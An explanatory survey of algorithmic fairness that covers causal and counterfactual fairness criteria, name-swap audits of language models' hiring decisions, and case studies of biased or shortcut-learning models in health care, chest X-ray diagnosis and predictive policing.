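Records of past decisions, like the invented firm's hiring files, often contain discrimination in the outcome itself. Grabowicz and colleagues propose judging a model by its error on fair decisions, even though it has to learn from unfair ones. This is possible without any examples of fair decisions if the developer knows what form the discrimination took, for instance that lenders added a fixed amount to one group's interest rates.

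Their loan example, with figures added, shows the method. Lenders set interest rates by income, then add one percentage point for non-white applicants and subtract one for white applicants. The two groups are the same size and have the same incomes, and 90 per cent of each group live in postcodes where their own group predominates. A model trained on income and postcode but not race will learn to use postcode as a stand-in for race, so it will discriminate indirectly. It will charge people in mostly non-white postcodes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points more than the fair rate and people in mostly white ones 0.8 points less.

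The remedy is to include race during training and neutralise it afterwards. With race available, the model attributes the extra charge to race and gives the postcode no weight. The developer then calculates each applicant's rate twice, once as white and once as non-white, and uses the average. The added and subtracted points cancel out, so everyone gets the rate their income justifies.

Grabowicz and colleagues prove that their version of this averaging gives the smallest possible error on fair decisions when the discrimination is direct and adds a fixed amount. The averaging would not help if the lenders had used the postcode as a proxy, because the postcode would then have a real effect in the records. It also would not correct incomes that past discrimination had lowered, an injustice of the kind that Hellman says accurate data can record.

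### Changing one detail in the input

A researcher who can run a model can test whether it responds to a name without drawing a causal graph. She changes the name on an application, leaves the rest alone and compares the answers. Economists have long run the same test on human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) reports that one such experiment, with more than 83,000 applications, found that distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers made contact by 2.1 percentage points.

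*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 language models the same kind of test. Each model decided whether to call each candidate in 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. The researchers also compared men's names with women's for 13 of the models. These are some of the differences in call rates, in percentage points.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
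|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

After the researchers corrected for the number of models tested, the figures below half a point could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured white or male names. Later models showed no clear preference or favoured Black and female names. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but they tested only finished models, and only one from before 2024. A name-swap test shows that a model responds to a name, but not where it learned to do so. Finding the cause would require running the same test on base models and after each stage of post-training, or changing the training data and retraining.

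The average gap also understates how often a name changes a decision, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but changing the name changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. The gap implies that about 2,180 of those decisions favoured the Black name and about 1,460 the white one. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, since a model can react to any small change in its input. Swapping one white name for another would show how often decisions change when race stays the same.

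Other recent audits differ on the size of such gaps and sometimes on whether they exist. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting and found that women's names received higher scores overall, though the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. In that study, none of the 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction for multiple tests, and asking a model to rank candidates instead of rating them made about as much difference as the names did.

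The direction of a bias can also depend on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as better qualified, yet recommended lower pay for her. An audit that covered only hiring or only pay would have found bias in just one direction.

Researchers also need to know exactly what they changed. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and all five models they tested estimated a higher average salary for the male version, by 1 to 3 per cent. But the versions differed in wording (such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women) as well as in name, title and pronouns. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they varied the two kinds of cue separately and had each model act once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior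 expert. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Even a name alone can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as ethnicity.

A swap test measures only the direct effect of the cue. At the invented university, changing the gender on an application would reveal the five-point penalty but none of the 24 points that come from the choice of department. A hiring model that isn't given names but gives lower scores to applicants from a women's college would pass a name-swap test and still disadvantage women.

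### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Changing a person's race or sex is harder to define than changing a name. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann question whether anyone can change a person's sex while holding everything else fixed. If being a woman in a given society partly consists of being steered towards some subjects and away from others, sex is not a separate cause that could change while the steering stayed the same. An arrow from gender to department in a causal diagram would then represent one thing as two, a cause and its effect.

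Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raise a related problem in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. Before asking how a law student would have done if she had been of another race, somebody has to decide which imagined world to compare with the real one. Her parents' income and her school might stay the same in that world, or they might be typical of the other group. Each choice can give a different answer, and the data do not determine which is right.

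Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing someone's race" is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because a plausible chain from race to outcome makes a claim of unfairness credible. In their view, an experiment with names changes one aspect of race, which is how others perceive it. Their reply is a good defence of name-swap tests, where the researcher can state exactly what she changed. It is a weaker defence of the law school model, because race enters its equations as a single number, with no account of which specific changes that number stands for.

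*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids the problem by proposing criteria that do not require imagining a change of race or sex. On the law school records, these criteria can lead to different judgements about the same models, so the philosophical disagreement has practical consequences.

### When fair predictions help nobody

A predictor that uses only background factors unrelated to group membership will produce the same distribution of predictions for every group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) therefore objects that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, the simpler rule that all groups should have the same rate of good outcomes. But a decision rule can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, a school could admit the same share of each group but choose the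 best applicants from one and pick at random from the other. It would then satisfy demographic parity while treating individuals very differently.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) discusses what it regards as a better criticism, that a fair score does not undo a disadvantage. A student who had poor schooling may still be less likely to graduate from a demanding course. The paper suggests that a college could first select applicants with an adequate chance of graduating and then rank them by the fair score. It argues that colleges should not simply accept unequal chances of graduating as inevitable.

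Nilforoshan and colleagues object more broadly that causal fairness rules can leave everyone worse off. In an invented example, a college has 200 places and 500 applicants from each of two groups. In one group 300 applicants are well prepared, and in the other 150 are, because their schools were worse. Well-prepared students graduate 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Every fact on the application is partly an effect of group membership, so under the weakest of Kusner and colleagues' three levels of assumption, the college can use none of them and must hold a lottery. On average, it admits 100 people from each group, 90 of the 200 are well prepared, and 136 graduate. If it instead admitted 100 well-prepared applicants from each group, the mix of groups would be the same and 180 would graduate.

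Anyone who cares about graduation, diversity or both should prefer the second policy. The less prepared applicants who would have won the lottery might not prefer it, so "everyone" is an overstatement. The college can also avoid the lottery by making a stronger assumption, that unequal schooling explains the whole difference between the groups. It can then rank applicants within each group and take the top 100 from each, all of whom are well prepared. However, the college cannot confirm that assumption from its admissions records.

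### Graphs that data cannot verify

A missing variable can make discrimination look like equal treatment. Suppose a department admits 60 per cent of its male applicants and 60 per cent of its female applicants. An analyst whose graph contains only gender, department and admission will find no direct effect of gender on admission. But suppose the department admits 80 per cent of men with strong applications and 40 per cent of men with weak ones, while the figures for women are 70 and 30 per cent. If half of the men and three quarters of the women have strong applications, the women's rate is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 per cent, the same as the men's, because their stronger applications exactly offset the ten-point penalty.

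Records that include each applicant's strength would reveal the penalty, but adding more records without that information would not. Similarly, Berkeley's department A may have favoured women or may have received unusually strong applications from them, and the admission rates do not show which.

Even complete records and experiments leave parts of a causal model untested. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations but imply different answers about what would have happened to a particular person. They regard such models as conjectures to be revised when new data contradict them. One precaution is to require a predictor to be approximately fair under several rival models at once.

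Another option is to report a range, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does for fairness. In the department that admits 60 per cent of both sexes, the hidden penalty in points is 40 times the share of women who are strong, minus 20. An analyst who knows only that this share is between one half and three quarters can conclude that the penalty is between zero and ten points. Narrowing the range would require better information about the applicants, such as a blind assessment of their files.

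## What deployed systems have shown

Hospitals and police forces use predictive models to make decisions about people, and some of the best-known failures were hard to classify at first. Of the systems described here, only a health-care algorithm was in live use when researchers traced a disparity to its source. Most of the other evidence comes from tests on stored X-rays, simulations of police patrols, and pneumonia models that their developers decided not to use on patients.

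### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

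The project also tried a program that learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, though doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients die, and that among those who also have asthma, 6 per cent die when treated in intensive care and 20 per cent would die if sent home. A model that predicts a 6 per cent risk for a patient with asthma has learned a historical pattern, which is accurate only while hospitals keep treating these patients in intensive care. If a hospital sent such a patient home because of the prediction, the patient's risk would rise to 20 per cent.

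Testing the model on new records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem. Asthma patients in those records also received intensive care, so a model with the dangerous rule would score better than one without it. The researchers noticed the rule because they could read it and it contradicted medical knowledge.

The developers could easily remove the pattern once they knew about it. Logistic regression had learned it too, but they could change the weight for asthma to zero or a positive number, and they could have retrained the neural networks without the asthma column. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have rated them as low risk.

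Setting the weight for asthma to zero still underestimates the risk for an asthma patient who is sent home, because it gives her the same risk as a similar patient without asthma. The records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care, so the size of the correction has to come from medical knowledge.

Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 patients from the project with a method that draws a separate curve for each fact about a patient, plus a few charts for pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression on the same records, and doctors could inspect and redraw each curve. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspect these patients received earlier or more intensive care too. Patients without a result for a common blood test also had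 a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy.

The researchers found the asthma rule while they were still comparing methods, but some later accounts have made the case sound worse than it was. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) quotes one in which the system "instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home".

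### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Many American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The software automatically selected patients whose risk scores were in the top 3 per cent, and it referred others with scores above the 55th percentile to their doctors.

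The software did not use race as an input. Yet at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The disparity arose because the software predicted each patient's medical costs, which its maker used as a proxy for health needs. It predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 a year in medical costs and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients incurred an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients.

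Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poor access to transport, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned a Black doctor were more likely to accept recommended preventive care. The pattern is therefore systemic, and it is accurate about spending but misleading about illness. A test that changed only a patient's recorded race would have missed it, because the software never received data on race.

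The paper's headline figure comes from a simulation in which removing the disparity raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year, which no software could have known in advance.

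The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their target, and these are a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
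| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected. The patients selected this way were also sicker but less expensive to treat, so whether the change is an improvement depends partly on whether the programme is meant to improve health or save money.

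The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted costs, and kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

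Since only the target changed, this is strong evidence that the target caused most of the disparity. But the new index included a measure of health, so some improvement on such a measure was expected. The figures also show only whom the software would select, not whether those patients became healthier.

Doctors had the final say over many enrolments but did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9 per cent.

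### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested image classifiers on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health, and 1.0 per cent of those from an Indiana hospital network.

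A model trained to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. The combined figure was higher because the model could gain by recognising the hospital. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the other images came from the NIH. In a random pair with one image of each kind, the pneumonia image will be from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH about 73 per cent of the time, and both will come from the same place about 25 per cent of the time. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one therefore has an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861.

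A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify it. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished every emergency-department image in the test from every inpatient one. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

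To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per source and the same overall rate of pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources. The last two columns give AUC.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | New images from the same two sources | Images from Indiana |
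|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the original hospitals, knowing which hospital an image came from gave no information about whether it showed pneumonia, and the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the original hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better the model scored on images from the original hospitals. The evidence that it became worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, which makes the estimates imprecise.

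The full model was still useful in Indiana despite its unbalanced training data. Its AUC there was 0.815, compared with 0.756 for a model trained only at Mount Sinai and 0.725 for one trained only at the NIH. The clearer danger is that a hospital would expect an AUC of 0.931 and get a much lower one.

The pattern is an artefact of how the data was collected, but it is partly based on fact. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so pneumonia probably was more common there. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which inflated the recorded rate. By the four standards for spurious correlations, the hospital cue generalises to new patients at the same two hospitals but not to others, and it is irrelevant to whether a particular patient's lungs are infected.

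Testing at more hospitals would not catch every problem of this kind. Zech and colleagues describe how a model for detecting collapsed lungs might learn to look for the chest tube doctors use to treat them. The tube would be a reliable clue at almost any hospital, but not in an emergency patient who hasn't been treated yet. Like the asthma rule, this clue depends on a decision that the model is supposed to inform.

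### When a better average hides worse results

Jarvis (2026) reports in an MIT News article, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75 per cent of patients at another. The claim in the underlying study is narrower.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 classifiers on four public collections of chest X-rays to judge whether an image showed any of a set of conditions. They tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on the new images, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an optimisation program to search for a subset of the new images in which this relationship reversed. It found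 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the total, for which the correlation was −0.60.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two models each read 1,000 new X-rays.

| | 750 selected images | Other 250 images | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 525 right (70%) | 240 right (96%) | 765 right (76.5%) |
| Model B | 555 right (74%) | 150 right (60%) | 705 right (70.5%) |

A hospital that looked only at the last column would buy model A, which is worse for three quarters of the images.

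A search through so many images could find a reversal specific to the models used, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. When the two sets had different network designs, the reversal was weaker but remained. Random selections of images kept the positive correlation, while the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. Difficult images or random labelling mistakes therefore do not explain the result.

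The 75 per cent figure counts images, not patients, and the training data came from several hospital systems. The negative correlation means that better models tended to do worse on the selected images, not necessarily that the best model became the worst. Chest X-rays were an extreme case among the datasets tested. In a set of pictures in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clear reversal was about 6 per cent of the new images.

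The regularity that caused the reversal is less clear. Some pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, were more common in the selected X-rays than in the full set (68 per cent compared with 61), and the mix of patients by sex and race also differed. The researchers attribute the reversal to spurious correlations, but different labelling rules could have a similar effect. If the fifth collection labelled pleural conditions differently, the models that had best learned the other collections' rules would have the most answers marked wrong. Comparing the labels with fresh readings by the same radiologists would help separate these explanations.

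### Patrols that confirm the forecast

Police can make a crime forecast look true by acting on it, whereas the asthma prediction would have become false if used. Police record more crimes where they patrol more, and if those records go into the next forecast, police who follow it will send more patrols to the same places.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests with estimated drug use in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use in each part of the city from a national health survey and a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in some largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

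The researchers then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading supplier of crime-forecasting software. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, but it would still have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar for both groups. When the researchers assumed that police would record 20 per cent more crimes in the places the algorithm chose, the gap between its forecasts for those places and for the rest of the city widened.

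Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the process with an urn of balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for those recorded in area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The researchers prove that if patrols find a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B, B will eventually receive all the patrols. To match the crime rates, it should receive only 11/21 of them, or 52.4 per cent.

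In a simplified example of how this can happen, police start by splitting 1,000 weekly patrols evenly between the areas. Each week after that, they divide the patrols in proportion to the crimes they recorded the week before. The figures do not include random variation.

| Week | Patrols sent to B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 52.4% | 48 | 58 |
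| 11 | 72.2% | 28 | 79 |
| 21 | 87.1% | 13 | 96 |
| 51 | 99.2% | 1 | 109 |

The split is right in week 2, but the forecast then treats the extra crimes found by the extra patrols as evidence that B is more dangerous. By week 51, B has about 130 times as much recorded crime as A, although the actual difference never changes. The forecast would look extremely accurate if it were checked against newly recorded crimes.

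The speed depends on how quickly the system discards old records. If police started with 100 records from each area and kept every record, B's share would take about 900 years to reach 72 per cent. Real systems usually put more weight on recent crimes. In a simulation of two Oakland areas, Ensign and colleagues gave each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. Within 1,000 simulated days, almost all the patrols were going to the area with more drug crime, although it should have received 56.7 per cent of them. Ensign and colleagues found similar results when they kept every record, but crime differed much more between these areas than in the 10 and 11 per cent example.

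Areas with equal crime rates can also receive unequal treatment indefinitely. Suppose the police start with 60 crime records from area A and 40 from area B, allocate patrols in proportion to those records, and find a crime on 10 per cent of patrols in either area. On average, A will receive 60 per cent of the patrols and produce 60 per cent of the new records, so the new data won't correct the original imbalance. If past discrimination caused that imbalance, the system will preserve it even if no officer is prejudiced now.

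Reports from residents weaken the feedback because they do not depend on where the patrols go. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight in the 10 and 11 per cent example, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives B 53.6 per cent of the patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4 per cent. But this result assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs. Few people may report drug use, and those who distrust the police may report fewer crimes of every kind.

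The researchers also propose a correction that requires no change to the forecasting software. If one of two areas receives 90 per cent of the patrols, the police, before updating the forecast, discard 90 per cent of the crimes that patrols discover there and 10 per cent of those from the other area. Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and patrols discover 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. After the correction, nine records remain from each. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts varied around the right split, while the uncorrected ones did not.

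These studies show what the published algorithm would do under stated assumptions, not how it affected real patrols. The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent tests are scarce because companies have not released their raw data. PredPol argues that leaving out race protects civil rights, but the Oakland results show that location can carry much of the same information. An article in the AI Incident Database reports mixed results from actual use. A study co-written by PredPol's founders found a small fall in property crime, but a study of a similar tool in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no decline in crime.

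### What field evidence adds and lacks

Records from real use can include outcomes that a laboratory test leaves out. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare risk scores with later illnesses and blood tests, so they did not have to assume that equal or unequal scores were fair. Testing a model on data from another hospital can also show that it depends on local conditions, which new records from the original hospital would not show.

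However, outsiders rarely have the access needed to find the cause. Barocas and colleagues explain that most audits feed information into a system and observe what comes out. This can reveal a gap between groups, but it is much harder to tell how much each cause contributes without access to the model or its training data.

Controlled comparisons are also difficult. A hospital could measure the untreated risk of asthma patients by withholding intensive care from a random half of them, but that would be unethical. The experiments with cost targets and pneumonia rates avoided this problem by retraining models on stored records. These experiments identified causes convincingly but could not show how doctors or patients would respond to the new models.

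These cases cannot show how often models fail in these ways, because researchers are more likely to publish a large failure with a clear explanation and can study only systems whose data they can obtain. The asthma rule came to light because one of the methods under comparison happened to be readable. The use of costs in health care is a partial exception. Obermeyer and colleagues report that an evaluation of the ten most widely used such algorithms measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Other products therefore probably had a similar problem, though its size would depend on how each one used the predictions.
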